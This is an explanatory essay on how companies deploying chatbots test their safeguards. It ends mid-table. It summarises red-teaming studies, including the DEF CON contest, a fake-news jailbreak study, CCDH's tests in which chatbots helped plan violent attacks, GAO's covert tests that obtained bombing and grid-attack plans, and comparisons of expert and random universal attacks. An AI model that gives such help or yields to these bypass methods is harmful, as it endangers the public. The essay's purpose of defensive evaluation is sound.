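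Proficiency testing adds an outside check. For many kinds of test, laboratories must enrol in an approved programme and participate successfully. The programme sends each laboratory samples whose values it doesn't know, and checks whether its answers fall within a set distance of the target value. This can reveal an error that a laboratory makes consistently and so never notices. Similarly, if both pharmacists who mark the bot's replies learned the same outdated maximum dose, they will agree with each other and pass a dangerous answer.

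A trade association could run something similar for pharmacy chains. Every quarter, it might write 50 new conversations, test every chain's bot on them, and have outside pharmacists mark the replies. This would cost much less than a full audit because the association wouldn't need access to the chains' systems. The conversations would have to be new each time because the chains could find the old ones in their logs.

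### Where the divided duty breaks down in medical AI

The laboratory rules cover tests on human specimens but not software that predicts illness from a patient's records, so hospitals that buy such software are in a position more like the pharmacy's.

The best-known warning is a sepsis prediction model from Epic, which makes hospital record software. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Outside researchers tested the model in 2021 and measured an AUROC of 0.63, which *Moving beyond the benchmarks* describes as far below the advertised performance. The AUROC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to one without it, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking would score 1.

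*Moving beyond the benchmarks* attributes most prediction failures in healthcare to differences between the patients a model is evaluated on and the patients it is used on. If that is why Epic's model failed, a check like the laboratory's on normal values could have warned each hospital. But a single AUROC can't establish the cause. The model might have been weaker than advertised everywhere, in which case the fault lay in the manufacturer's share of the work.

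Surveys have since asked American hospitals whether they test predictive models on their own patients' data. Healthcare Dive reported that 61% of hospitals using such models had tested them locally for accuracy and 44% for bias. A federal brief, *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI*, gives higher figures for 2024:

| Type of evaluation, 2024 | All or most models | Any models |
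|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 71% | 82% |
| Bias | 57% | 74% |
| Monitoring or evaluation after introduction | 58% | 79% |

The two sets of figures conflict less than they seem to. In the 2023 survey, 63% of hospitals had checked all or most of their models for accuracy and 44% for bias, so the lower percentages probably leave out hospitals that checked only a few. Hospitals also improved between 2023 and 2024. But the figures are self-reported, only about half of the hospitals asked responded, and "evaluated" could mean anything from a proper study to a brief look at some records. In 2024, 15% did not know whether anyone had evaluated their models for accuracy, even though the survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's information technology.

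Hospitals that depend most on models built by others are often the least likely to test them. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*, local evaluation was more common among hospitals that built their own models. The researchers think this is probably because building and evaluating a model take similar skills. Independent and rural hospitals also tend to have fewer resources. A retailer that buys a chatbot because it has no AI staff similarly lacks the skills to test it.

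These surveys cover models that classify patients or give them a risk score. By 2025, American hospitals used generative AI more widely than predictive AI (*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*). Written answers are harder to check than scores, so the rates for predictive models may overstate how much hospitals check AI overall.

#### "Checked by someone who is responsible for it"

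When a duty is divided, everyone may assume somebody else has done it. For *Requirements and key factors for the successful implementation of AI*, Goerss, Byskov and colleagues (2026) interviewed 55 people in Denmark, Sweden, Germany and Poland, including clinicians, hospital managers and AI developers. One radiologist, who had no time to check the software, assumed that "every icon that lands on my desktop has been checked" by someone responsible, and thought that questioning a certified product's validity was other people's job.

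Goerss and colleagues conclude that most physicians see themselves as users and that many assume "the hospital" or "the manufacturer" has dealt with validation. They think current certification suits AI poorly, so they argue that users have to do the quality control, and they call the result a "dangerous gap in responsibility". There is little evidence of how common the assumption is. The formal analysis covered only the 16 interviews and group discussions from Rostock, Germany, although colleagues at the other sites compared the findings with their own. But the radiologist's attitude is reasonable for someone with a full list of scans to read, so others probably share it.

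The laboratory rules address this problem by specifying who must approve the verification and requiring the laboratory to keep the actual measurements for inspectors. Hospitals tend to spread responsibility for AI more widely. In the 2024 survey, 74% said more than one person or group was accountable for evaluating predictive models, and a quarter named four. Several reviewers may catch more faults than one, but if a committee, a department head and the IT staff are all accountable, each has some reason to think another has checked the model.

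Awais and Rehman (2026), in *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI*, argue that each hospital should decide who owns a model locally, who reviews its performance and who can switch it off. They also propose a minimum process for hospitals without data scientists. Staff would collect a representative set of local scans, define what the tool is for, and compare its output with radiologists' readings or another accepted standard, checking the results separately for the main scanners and care settings. After launch, they would track how many alerts the tool raises and how often radiologists overrule it. This opinion article reports no trial of the method, but an ordinary department could do the work it describes. A pharmacy could do something similar, using its own customers' questions and its own pharmacists' judgment.

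Awais and Rehman also distinguish between validating a model, adjusting its threshold and retraining it. They expect every hospital to validate locally. Adjusting a threshold may be permissible, depending on the product and the hospital's own governance. Retraining almost always needs the vendor's involvement and a regulator's review. A deployer's contract with a provider could make the same distinctions, so that the pharmacy would know which changes it would be solely responsible for.

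### What laboratories have that deployers lack

A laboratory can pass or fail a verification because the manufacturer has stated numerical limits. Stelling and colleagues found that providers seldom state any for their safeguards. Providers could publish a failure rate with some of the conversations behind it, for deployers to rerun. Those conversations might then end up in the training data of later models, which would do better on them than on new ones, so providers would have to keep replacing them. Blood samples don't have this problem, because testing them doesn't change the analyser.

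Laboratories can also buy reference material with a known amount of cholesterol. The pharmacy has something close to this for questions about maximum doses, because the leaflet gives a number. It has no such reference for a customer who writes that she is tired of everything, because experienced counsellors may disagree about the right reply. Radiologists have a milder version of this problem. Awais and Rehman call the lack of reliable right answers a bottleneck, and suggest that after launch hospitals review a sample of the cases where the software and the radiologist disagreed. The pharmacy could review conversations in which a customer rephrased a question several times or asked to speak to a person.

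A less obvious difference is that a laboratory measures along a scale. It can check an instrument's calibration with as few as three values, near zero, in the middle and near the top, because an instrument that is right at all three is probably right in between. Questions in ordinary language don't fall along a scale, so a bot that answers correctly about ibuprofen and paracetamol may still give a wrong answer about a cold remedy that contains one of them. The pharmacy therefore has to sample every kind of question it allows, and it will need far more test cases than a laboratory does for a cholesterol test.

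Laboratory rules also require competent staff. Some deployers may not have them, so the duty can't be divided the same way for every deployer. A pharmacy chain employs pharmacists, even if none of them has designed a test. A furniture shop whose bot receives a message from a suicidal customer may employ nobody who can judge the reply. For that safeguard, the provider or an outside tester would have to write the test cases and grade the replies, and the shop would check only that the helpline number is right for its country and that the reply appears on its website.

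Unlike blood tests, AI safeguards also face attackers who adapt. A laboratory can look up which medicines interfere with a test, and the list will still be useful next year. An attacker who finds one method blocked will look for another, so a pharmacy that tested its bot against every published attack in March would know little about April's attacks. Laboratory procedures don't address this, so the duty has to fall mainly on the provider, which sees a wider range of attacks. The pharmacy would remain responsible for the openings it created, such as letting the bot read its suppliers' web pages.

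## How deployers check safeguards in practice

All four views leave the deployer with something to test, even if it is only whether the helpline number appears on its own website. How much protection this gives depends on how companies test in practice. The studies below, most of them small, suggest that much of the testing is informal, with a few people typing in questions, reading the answers and deciding whether they look right. This is arguably validation, since the testers know the product and often its users, but they can easily miss a failing safeguard.

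### Ad hoc, exploratory and scripted testing

In an ad hoc check like the pharmacy's, testers make up questions without a plan. In exploratory testing, they also make up questions as they go, but they work towards a goal, often written down as a "charter", and use each answer to choose the next question. In scripted testing, they write the questions and expected results beforehand.

| | Ad hoc | Exploratory | Scripted |
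|---|---|---|---|
| **Settled beforehand** | Nothing | A goal, such as "find out when the bot asks about other medicines" | Every question and what counts as a pass |
| **When a reply looks odd** | The tester may or may not pursue it | The tester follows it up with related questions | The tester records a fail and moves to the next case |
| **Left afterwards** | Impressions | Notes on what the tester tried and found | Results that someone else can reproduce and compare |
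| **Most useful for** | A quick look at a new version | Problems nobody had thought of | Known requirements |

The pharmacy could have turned its ad hoc check into an exploratory one with almost no extra work by giving each of the ten employees a charter, such as children's doses or customers who sound desperate, and asking them to save their conversations.

### What student developers did

*Testing the Untestable?* (Magalhaes, Santos and colleagues, 2025) analysed 99 reports by third-year software engineering students. The students worked in 21 teams, and each team built an application with a language model as a core feature and put it online. ChatGPT picked out the passages about testing, and two researchers checked them all against the original reports.

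Exploratory testing was the most common approach, followed by ad hoc testing. Fewer teams used scripted tests. Some teams wrote automated tests for small pieces of the code around the model, and fewer wrote them for several parts working together. Most teams combined methods. The researchers give no counts, so it is unclear how much more common exploratory testing was.

The students' testing may not have been ahead. One student whose testing the researchers classed as exploratory wrote that the team "mainly tried different prompts and analyzed the results", which could equally describe an ad hoc check. The students also had a reason to make their testing sound planned, because the reports counted towards their final evaluation.

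The students reported that data got lost or garbled between parts of the application, that replies came back in the wrong format, and that small changes in wording produced very different answers. One team's recipe application listed ingredients that were not in the user's photo. These are all functional failures rather than harmful answers that a safeguard should have stopped. Yet several teams built tools for estimating calories or tracking diets, which people with eating disorders might well use. The researchers did not ask about safeguards, so some teams may have tested them without mentioning it. But a team checking whether its calorie counter works has little reason to test it with the messages someone with anorexia would send.

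It is hard to tell whether professionals would do better. The students were taught exploratory and scripted testing and earned marks for using it, so they may have tested more carefully than a small company facing a launch date. But professionals have more experience, customers to lose and sometimes experts to ask. The students are probably a fair guide to how developers new to language models would test, but a poor guide to how a bank with a compliance department would. Magalhaes and colleagues do not claim that their findings generalise statistically.

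### What professionals describe

In *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, Lee and Kahng (2026) interviewed five practitioners who were building products such as banking chatbots and summaries of call-centre conversations. The practitioners' test cases were often just a list of examples in a shared document. Colleagues and early users kept running into situations nobody had anticipated, and the team would typically add a rule to the prompt and quickly check whether it worked.

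One practitioner described sessions of an hour or two in which three developers sent about 100 queries in total and settled on the system prompt if the results looked good. The same person said the team had put its guardrails in the system prompt because separate filters would have slowed the replies. If both remarks concern the same product, the team settled on its main safeguard after half as many queries as the pharmacy's staff tried.

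Practitioners with business clients said they put in more effort. They tested for harmful, biased or embarrassing answers and for things a client had forbidden, such as mentioning a competitor. Some hired outside firms when they felt they lacked the expertise.

van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, interviewed 19 professionals between February and May 2025. Most built products on other companies' models, which makes them close to deployers in the sense used here. Twelve started with what they called "vibe checks", and only three of them could explain at all clearly what they did. Eleven were trying to make their methods more systematic, though most had not got as far as they wanted. Only six described documenting and sharing their practices.

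But few of them relied on informal checks alone. Fifteen of the 19 worked with subject experts, such as lawyers who checked legal answers, and 17 collected feedback from users. One designer building a creative writing assistant ran the same prompt for each fictional character, entered the results in a huge spreadsheet and marked them out of ten. She still called the final judgement "vibes", but someone else could have repeated her test. The pharmacy's check looks less thorough by comparison, mainly because no pharmacist was assigned to mark the answers.

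Informal testing also happens at large companies. *Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2024) draws on 26 interviews and 332 survey responses from product teams at Microsoft. According to van der Maden and colleagues' summary, only 36.3% had proper evaluation mechanisms and 46.5% chose their measures ad hoc. These figures are two years old and cover evaluation in general, so they don't show how many teams tested their safeguards. But Microsoft sells safety filters to other companies and presumably has more expertise than a retailer.

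Evidence from an online forum is weaker. *A Software Engineering Perspective on Testing Large Language Models* (Hudson, Jit and colleagues, 2024) found testing terms in about 0.8% of 11,344 discussions on a Reddit forum about language models. The forum's users are a mixed group, and people can test a product without using textbook terms, so we can infer little about companies from the low figure.

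Some deployers do much more. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) describes how GovTech Singapore, the government's technology agency, tested two chatbots before releasing them to the public, using a list of risks specific to its setting. The tests revealed risks in time for the developers to deal with them. The two chatbots also responded quite differently because of their configurations and contexts. The agency then began building a shared testing platform so that each team would not have to set up its own tests. This is the agency's own account, but it shows that a deployer can test safeguards systematically before launch.

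This evidence doesn't show what share of companies do any testing of their safeguards before launch. Van der Maden and colleagues recruited unpaid participants through professional networks, social media and conferences, and people who volunteer an hour to discuss evaluation probably take it more seriously than most.

### Why informal checks miss failures

People tend to trust a chatbot too soon. In *Why Johnny Can't Prompt*, Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues (2023) watched ten people try to build a chatbot by writing instructions for GPT-3, an early language model. Four were professional programmers, three were amateur programmers and three had little or no programming experience. They tried whatever change occurred to them next, and were prone to generalise from one success instead of testing the bot across the situations it would meet. Today's models are far more capable, which may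 make this mistake more tempting because a first answer is more likely to be good. Qian Yang, one of the researchers, gave an example close to the pharmacy's in a *Community Perspective* interview for AI2050, a research fellowship programme. She called it "very dangerous" to trust ChatGPT with medical advice just because it had given correct-sounding answers to three questions.

Testers also look for evidence that confirms their suspicions. Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs*, gave six practitioners at a technology company half an hour to find faults in one of two language models using a tool called AdaTest++. Two participants who suspected that a model was bad at arithmetic did not save the sums it got right. Another, looking for bias against Mormons, asked the tool for biased sentences about them but not for unbiased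 ones. Unbiased sentences might have shown whether merely mentioning Mormons affected the model.

These participants had been told to find failures, so they were biased towards believing that the model was broken. The pharmacy's staff, who expected to launch their bot, might have been biased towards believing that it worked, although the study did not test this. An employee who thinks the bot is good at children's doses might ask about a six-year-old and then an eight-year-old. A question about a baby too young for the medicine would be a better test, because the bot is more likely to get it wrong.

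What people think to test also depends on what happens to be around them. In the same study, one participant wrote maths questions because a child's maths textbook was lying nearby, and another recalled questions they often typed into a search engine. The six participants created 27 topics of their own, only two of which overlapped. This variety is partly because they were working on two different tasks, but it still suggests that ten employees with 20 prompts each would cover more topics than one employee with 200, and that an eleventh would add something new.

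Even people who try to be thorough soon run out of difficult cases to test. Lee and Kahng asked 16 university students to write instructions for a model that moderates online comments, which is a kind of safeguard. Each student worked for up to ten minutes in a plain editor, where they had to make up their own test comments, and for up to ten minutes with a tool that suggested difficult ones.

| | Plain editor | With the tool |
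|---|---|---|
| Average number of test comments | 7.9 | 14.2 |
| Share of test comments that exposed an error | 27% | 52% |
| Agreement with the student's own judgement of 20 real comments (F1 score) | 0.56 | 0.69 |

The F1 score, which has a maximum of 1, combines the share of unacceptable comments the model catches with the share of its flags that are correct. The tool was designed to suggest hard cases, which partly explains the gap in the second row. The last row is more informative because it shows that the students' instructions matched their intentions better when they had the tool. But the tool also suggested improvements to the instructions, so better test cases may not be the only reason for the improvement. Four students using the plain editor ended up with instructions that produced the same verdicts as the original ones on all 20 comments.

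Without written criteria, people's standards can change as they read a model's answers. Lee and Kahng point to earlier research on this "criteria drift". After 15 fluent replies, an employee may accept a vague reply that would have seemed unsafe at the start. Drift can also be useful, because people often don't know what they want from a reply until they have seen a few bad ones. The pharmacy could let its staff read some answers first, then write the criteria and apply them to new answers.

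When a check reveals a fault, the team may be unable to trace its cause. Van der Maden and colleagues found that practitioners often could not tell whether the prompt, the retrieval of documents or the model was to blame. The easiest response is to reword the prompt until the system answers the failed question correctly, but this may leave the fault in place for every similar question. One student in Magalhaes and colleagues' study described rewording prompts in much this way.

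### What the pharmacy's 200 prompts could find

The staff's prompts are most likely to expose a safeguard that is missing entirely, unless something else hides the gap. If nobody has connected the handover to a pharmacist, the first employee who asks for a person will discover it. The model's training can hide the fact that the self-harm filter is off, because the model may still respond safely without it.

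The prompts also have a fair chance of triggering common failures, since staff who serve customers know many of the questions customers ask. But the failures may go unnoticed if no pharmacist reads the replies or if the staff send only single messages.

The staff would find rare failures only by luck. A few employees might try to provoke the bot for fun, but a determined attacker would do much more. Because the staff tested only once, before launch, they could not catch failures that appear after an update.

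The pharmacy should still do the exercise. It takes a morning, and staff can repeat it whenever the bot changes. Staff know that customers ask for "the blue inhaler" or use a brand name that was discontinued years ago, which an outside tester might never think to try. They may also notice problems that no written criterion covers. One practitioner in van der Maden et al.'s study showed colleagues an imperfect prototype so that they would see its errors and start thinking about how to prevent them.

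Van der Maden and colleagues go further and argue that informal judgement is a necessary response to unpredictable models, and that researchers should support it instead of trying to replace it. This is convincing for qualities such as tone, which are hard to quantify, but much less so for a maximum dose, because the leaflet already states it. Checking a reply to a customer in crisis does require judgement, but that judgement should come from a counsellor, who can write down the reasons.

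Informal checks are therefore better seen as preparation for validation than as validation itself. Another practitioner interviewed, who worked on tools for law enforcement, used them this way. He first tried some prompts by hand to learn what to look for. He then generated a larger set of answers with different models and settings and asked users to rate them, whereas the pharmacy only tried prompts by hand.

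None of these studies measured how many safeguard failures a professional team's usual checks catch. Interviews can't measure this, because people can't report failures they missed. In a field study, researchers could recruit 40 companies about to launch a chatbot and, with a manager's consent, plant known faults in a test copy of each company's chatbot: a disabled filter, a wrong helpline number, a dangerous answer that appears only in the third message. Staff would run their normal checks without knowing what the faults were, and the researchers would count how many they found. If half of the companies also gave their testers written charters, the researchers could test whether that small amount of planning affects how many faults they find.

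## What non-experts find when they try to break safeguards

The pharmacy's ten employees asked questions they expected from customers. They might have found more problems if someone had told them to make the bot fail, because they would then have kept trying after a refusal, as a person who wants a dangerous answer does. If people with no background in AI can find serious failures this way, any company can usefully attack its own chatbot in an afternoon. Otherwise, providers and specialist firms have to do that work.

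In studies of non-experts, the term usually means people without expertise in AI, whatever else they know. A pharmacist who knows nothing about language models would count as a non-expert, but could spot a wrong dose that a professional red teamer might miss.

### A hacker convention and 92 volunteers

The best-known early test took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, an annual hacker convention in Las Vegas. In 50-minute sessions, 2,244 contestants chose from 21 tasks and tried to make eight language models fail at them. They submitted 2,702 conversations in which they thought they had succeeded, and graders decided which ones counted. Success depended heavily on the task. Wrong sums and false claims about places were among the easier failures to produce, but safeguards are not usually designed to prevent those errors.

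The contest showed that a crowd can produce many failures in a few days, but its results don't reliably show how likely any one person is to succeed. Contestants submitted little more than one conversation each on average, they chose their own tasks, and the scoring encouraged them to choose easy ones. Visitors to a hacker convention are also not typical of the public, although the organisers brought in college students too.

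*Don't Listen To Me* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a smaller study, compared 92 people with different levels of self-rated expertise, all of whom had used ChatGPT before. The researchers called the half who rated themselves between 1 and 5 out of 10 "novices" and the half who rated themselves 6 or higher "experts". Everyone tried to get GPT-3.5 to write a believable fake news story that it was supposed to refuse. They could try as often as they liked and stop whenever they wanted, and each received a $15 gift card. Half of each group could also ask ChatGPT for help with their prompts.

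The researchers scored every reply by hand for how much forbidden detail it contained and recorded each person's best score. The experts were more likely to reach the top scores and to succeed in several different ways. Some novices failed every time, but others succeeded, and their approaches were more varied than those of the experts, who mostly imitated prompts already in circulation. Help from ChatGPT made no statistically significant difference (p = 0.12).

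Of the 46 novices, 39 began by simply asking for the fake story, compared with 11 of the 46 experts, and the model refused every time. Nearly half of the novices then made small changes to the request, which also failed. A novice who stopped at that point would have concluded that the safeguard worked, and an employee of the pharmacy with 20 prompts and other work to do might well stop there.

The study shows that people could succeed without expertise in language models, but it doesn't show that amateurs are as good as experts. Participants rated their own expertise, and few gave themselves 8 or more, so the "experts" were probably closer to enthusiasts than professionals. GPT-3.5 was also much weaker than the models companies deploy now, and its safeguards were much simpler.

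Yu and colleagues also took 766 prompts that had failed in the human study and had a program rewrite each one up to 100 times, using what they had learned from successful prompts. Rewritten versions of 729 of them (95%) got the model to write the fake story. So even in 2024, the participants' failures were weak evidence that the model could withstand a more persistent attacker.

### Ten chatbots and users who mention violence

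In a more recent test, the testers hardly had to get around any safeguards. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, and CNN's investigations unit tested ten popular chatbots. According to Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful*, the researchers posed as users who signalled an interest in committing violence, in scenarios that reflected real American and European attacks.

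Testers tried 18 scenarios on ten chatbots in November and December 2025. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that the chatbots gave "actionable assistance" in about 75% of responses and discouraged violence in 12%. Perplexity assisted in every response and Meta AI in 97%. Claude discouraged violence in 76%. If each chatbot gave the same number of responses, the other nine discouraged violence in about 5% of theirs on average.

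CCDH published the results in March 2026 as "Killer Apps". In IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests*, the group's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, says a user could move from a vague impulse to a more detailed plan "within minutes". The article also reports that Character.AI, a service for talking to fictional characters, actively encouraged violence in seven test cases.

Most of these failures came from fairly direct requests, and a deployer's own staff could find failures like them. The testers needed realistic scenarios and a willingness to ask unpleasant questions, but apparently no knowledge of how language models work. A deployer that has never tested its bot with the kind of message an angry or violent customer might send can't assume the bot will handle one well.

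The 75% figure depends on what counts as assistance. ChatGPT, for instance, offered campus maps when testers asked about school violence. A campus map is usually public and harmless to give a new student, so offering one counts as a failure only because of what the user had already said. An ordinary reader can make that judgement, but the 75% figure does not measure whether the map would have made an attack easier, which would take other evidence to show.

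Companies replied that they had changed their models since the tests. That is plausible, since at least three months passed between testing and publication, but it doesn't show that the changes fixed these failures. Rerunning the same 18 scenarios on the new versions would test whether the failures remain.

### The Government Accountability Office's covert tests

In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts audits and investigations for Congress, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok without telling the companies. It released the results on 18 November. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* says two of the platforms produced feasible information for a bombing intended to cause mass casualties, and the other two for an attack on the electrical grid. Each took less than 12 hours.

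In every test the platform refused requests, removed information or suspended the account, but the investigators got past these safeguards with what GAO calls common techniques. CCDH found a different failure, in which chatbots often helped without much resistance.

*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the test design in more detail. GAO randomly assigned the two scenarios to the four platforms. The investigators opened individual subscriber accounts and began with prompts they had prepared from material by NIST, MITRE (a nonprofit research organisation) and academics. These prompts failed on all four platforms, but the investigators succeeded when they improvised in response to what each chatbot said. They had planned to give up on a platform after 24 working hours, but every test took less than 12.

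The testers were GAO investigators posing as ordinary people with limited AI knowledge. Brinsa does not report how much the investigators themselves knew about AI, but they had consulted the research on the subject, which few members of the public would do. GAO acknowledges that the time needed could vary with the user's experience. The tests are good evidence that someone with a normal account, no inside information and well-known methods can succeed within two working days, but weaker evidence about a complete novice.

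GAO put more effort into judging success than most testers do. It consulted a bomb squad commander and a specialist from an association of electric companies, visited suggested sites, and checked whether the suggested materials were available. It did not build anything and could not verify every step. It used "viable" to mean that a person could probably carry out the plan with the information provided, not that the attack would succeed. Mascaro (2026), in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*, reports that the investigators found mistakes, including roads in the wrong place. GAO also says the information was not new. The platforms added speed by assembling it within hours instead of weeks or months.

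All four companies told GAO that their products had improved since the tests, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). Anthropic accepted that a determined tester can get harmful content from an AI system, but said it could not verify GAO's findings. It also disputed the comparison between models. GAO ran only one test on each platform and did not publish which platform gave which result, so nobody can use the tests to rank the platforms.

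#### Three bad replies out of 325

Brinsa reports that OpenAI reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses to GAO and found that three, or less than 1%, fell short of its current policy. Kevin Walsh of GAO described a similar review to FedScoop. One of the companies, which he did not name, had told GAO that it sorted more than 300 prompts and found that about a third got harmless answers, a third got refusals and a third got redirections towards something less harmful. Walsh replied that GAO still got the information it was after.

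OpenAI's count and Walsh's reply are compatible. If a deployer had sent those 325 prompts as a test and graded each response separately, it would have reported a 99% pass rate. That figure is somewhat useful for ordinary customers, but an attacker can ignore the 322 acceptable responses and use the other three.

Marking replies separately can also hide harm that builds up over a conversation. The pharmacy's bot might correctly state the maximum daily dose of ibuprofen in one reply, then recommend a cold remedy in the next without mentioning that it also contains ibuprofen. A pharmacist who saw the two replies on different rows of a spreadsheet might pass both, even though a customer who followed them could take too much ibuprofen.

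Some of the platforms' responses came only after the tests had ended, when the investigators already had their answers. One company suspended the covert account, and two others deleted parts of the chat history the next day, although GAO could not tell whether the deletions were safeguards or errors. Late enforcement can still stop someone from returning for more answers.

### What expertise adds

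The clearest recent comparison of expert and automated attacks comes from *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested four leading models in July 2026 for FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. They collected 67 components that an attacker might combine into a prompt. A program built 1,000 attacks by combining components at random, and experts built another 500 from the same collection. The researchers called an attack universal if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats.

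| Model | Universal attacks among 1,000 random ones | Universal attacks among 500 expert-guided ones |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

An expert's attack was about 12 times as likely as a random one to be universal on Grok, and about 26 times as likely on Gemini. Experts' attacks were also more likely to work in three or more of the five areas, while random ones tended to work in only one.

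But the experts mostly succeeded in the same places as random search. Timm and colleagues ranked the ten combinations of the two weaker models and five areas by each method's success rate, and the two rankings were almost identical (a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 is a perfect match). They conclude that expertise improved attacks on weaknesses that random search had already exposed, but did not uncover different kinds of weakness.

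This conclusion is probably too strong as a claim about expertise in general. Both methods drew on the same 67 components, so the experts could not invent anything new. The study also left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies. GAO's investigators succeeded only after they began adapting, and adapting may be where a skilled person has the biggest advantage over a fixed list.

Specialists had found, adapted and tested the components used in the random search, so even the random attacks contained a good deal of expertise, and the search doesn't show what a novice could do alone. It cost an average of $58 for each universal attack it found on Grok and $278 on Gemini. Yu and colleagues' rewriting program had a similar implication two years earlier. Someone with little skill can achieve a lot with tools that skilled people have built, so a deployer shouldn't estimate the threat from amateurs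 from what its own staff come up with unaided.

Neither method found a universal attack on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so the comparison can't measure whether expertise helps against well-defended models. Anthropic's experience with its Constitutional Classifiers suggests that expertise matters more against such models. Experts with automated tools and a lot of time broke a version that participants in its reward programme had not broken.

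The zeros can be consistent with GAO's success against Claude and ChatGPT a few months earlier, because the two tests set very different standards. Timm and colleagues counted only attacks that worked on most requests in a whole area, while GAO needed one feasible plan. A model can resist every general-purpose attack in a collection and still fail against a patient person with a single goal. The companies had also released new versions between the two tests, though Timm and colleagues found no universal attacks on the earlier Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 either.

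Professional testers also get very different results on different models. The Next Web reported that researchers at Cisco, a networking and security company, tried to get information about biological weapons from 15 models, with success rates from 8% to 88% across the models. A tester's success may therefore depend more on the model than on the tester's skill, and an amateur who breaks a weak model has not shown more skill than a professional who fails to break a strong one.

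Experts may also be better at recognising how serious a flaw is. OpenAI reports that when CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested one of its agents, the testers found vulnerabilities that they first thought attackers could not use. After further analysis, they built an attack that worked about half the time and let them impersonate the user on other websites where the user had logged in. Someone without their training might have found the same flaws and reported them as minor or not at all.

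### Finding a failure and showing that few remain

Non-experts broke some safeguards quickly, while others withstood large numbers of attacks by professionals. This is partly because some products are much weaker than others, and partly because people use "testing" to describe tasks that differ greatly in difficulty.

Finding at least one failure is the easiest task, because the tester needs only one bad reply, can choose where to look, and can keep trying. Persistence and a fresh point of view help a lot, more than knowledge of language models does. CCDH's testers found failures this way, as did the novices who got their fake news story from GPT-3.5.

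Finding the worst failure is harder. The tester needs subject knowledge to know what the worst outcome would be, and may need AI expertise to get past any safeguards against it. Someone on the pharmacy's staff might get the bot to be rude about a competitor and think the test had gone well. A pharmacist would look for a medicine where a small dosing error can kill, and might need a red teamer's help to get the bot to make that error.

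Showing that few failures remain is a different task because it requires counting them. Testers have to define which conversations they care about, draw a fair sample and check every conversation in it. Attack exercises don't do this, even when experts run them, because attackers try what they expect to work. GAO's tests weren't designed to measure what share of conversations about explosives go wrong, and they can't be used to estimate it.

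A non-expert's success in breaking a safeguard should therefore count for much more than a non-expert's failure. If a cashier gets the pharmacy's bot to recommend a dangerous dose, and a pharmacist confirms that it is dangerous, the flaw is as real as if a professional had found it, and the pharmacy should fix it before launch. If ten cashiers try for an afternoon and get nothing, the pharmacy has learned that the bot is not extremely easy to break, but very little about what a determined attacker would find.

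An afternoon of testing by the pharmacy's staff is therefore still worthwhile. The pharmacy could set up a test copy of the bot and offer a prize to whoever gets it to give the most dangerous advice about an ordinary medicine, leaving weapons and similar subjects to the provider. Finding even one bad dose would be worth many times the cost of the prize and a few hours' wages.

### Who takes part and who judges the harm

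Testers who take part in studies tend to be more motivated than employees would be. DEF CON's contestants had chosen to spend part of a convention attacking chatbots, and covert testing is part of the job for GAO's investigators. The pharmacy's staff may be busy, or may not want to embarrass the manager who commissioned the bot. A prize helps if they are busy. If they are worried about embarrassing the manager, it would be better if the results went to someone who won't be embarrassed by a delayed launch.

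Published results are also selective. Like Common Sense Media, CCDH is an advocacy group that gets more attention when it finds faults. The chatbots did give those replies, but published headline rates may be higher than a deployer would find in its own product, particularly if the product has a narrow purpose and extra filters.

Judging whether an output is harmful is a problem in almost all of this work. It was a minor problem in Yu and colleagues' study, because anyone can recognise a fake news story, but judging harm is much harder in biology. SFist (2026) reported on scientists who said chatbots had given them advice on creating biological weapons. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the outputs reflected public information and did not enable real-world harm, and experts said an attack would still take significant expertise beyond a chatbot's instructions.

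The scientists and the companies may both be right, because they are partly answering different questions. If a chatbot discusses a subject its rules prohibit, the safeguard has failed even if the same facts are in a library. Whether the answer would help someone commit an attack depends on what that person already knows and can easily look up. GAO tried to assess practical usefulness, which took specialists and site visits. A company that can't afford that should at least decide before the test whether a failure means breaking the rule or giving an attacker practical help. Otherwise, when testers report a serious breach and developers reply that the information was already on the internet, they will have no agreed way to settle the dispute.

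Most deployers have easier access to a specialist. The pharmacy's own pharmacists should read every conversation from the afternoon when staff tried to break the safeguards, including those nobody entered for the prize. At DEF CON, contestants submitted only the conversations in which they thought they had succeeded, so the graders never saw model failures that the contestants hadn't recognised.

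## How much a clean test result proves

The pharmacy's ten employees sent 200 prompts and saw no failures. We can calculate how much that result proves if we assume, generously, that every prompt tested one of the two safeguards, the prompts were a fair sample of what customers will ask, each result was independent of the others, and the staff would have noticed any failure.

### The chance of seeing a failure

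If the safeguards fail in a share *p* of the conversations that need them, *n* independent tests will all pass with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of seeing at least one failure is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, the same formula that applied to the 15 people in a simulated-use test.

If a safeguard fails on 1 in 1,000 prompts, the chance that all 200 test prompts pass is 0.999^200, or 82%. The staff therefore have only an 18% chance of seeing a failure that customers would encounter about five times a day.

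| True failure rate | Failures in use, at 5,000 relevant conversations a day | Chance that 200 tests reveal one | Tests needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 250 a day | More than 99.9% | 59 |
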